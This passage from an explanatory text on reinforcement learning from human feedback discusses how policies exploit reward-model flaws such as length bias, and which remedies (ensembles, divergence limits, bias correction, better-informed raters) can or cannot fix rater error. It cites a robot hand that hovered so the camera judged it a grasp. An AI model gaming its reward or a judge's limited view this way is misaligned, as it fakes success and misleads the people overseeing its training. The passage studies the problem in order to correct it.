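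Correcting for one feature may also lead the policy to exploit another, which could be why Rafailov and colleagues' length penalty did not help. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists several attempts to stop policies exploiting length, including separating length from the rest of the reward, using ensembles and merging reward models. It concludes that a full solution is still far off.

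### Which remedies can reach rater error

Most of these remedies make a reward model better at predicting its raters' judgments or prevent the policy from exploiting the model's prediction errors, so they do not help when the raters are wrong.

The robot hand that hovered in front of the ball shows how the remedies differ. Every member of an ensemble trained on the same judgements would give the hovering a high score. New labels from the same camera angle would support that score, and adversarial training would not identify the hovering as a mistake unless the judge had a better view. Stopping early or limiting the KL or chi-squared divergence could keep the hand from hovering too often, but would also limit how much it could learn about grasping.

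A chi-squared limit can bound the effect of rater error as well as reward model error, if s measures the difference between the score and what the designers want. Estimating s this way requires judgements more reliable than the training labels. Direct bias correction can go further and override a preference that all the raters share, because the developers decide that it is a mistake. However, they must first know about the bias, and they may be wrong to remove it.

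Better-informed judgements can also correct errors that nobody has identified in advance. A second camera would have been enough for the robot hand.

The choice of final test affects whether these improvements can be seen. Frick and colleagues measured success by visitors' votes, so a reward model that gave higher scores to a style the visitors liked would have seemed better than it was. When they adjusted the votes for style, accuracy on human comparisons became a slightly weaker predictor of the results, while tests based on verifiably correct answers predicted them as well as before.
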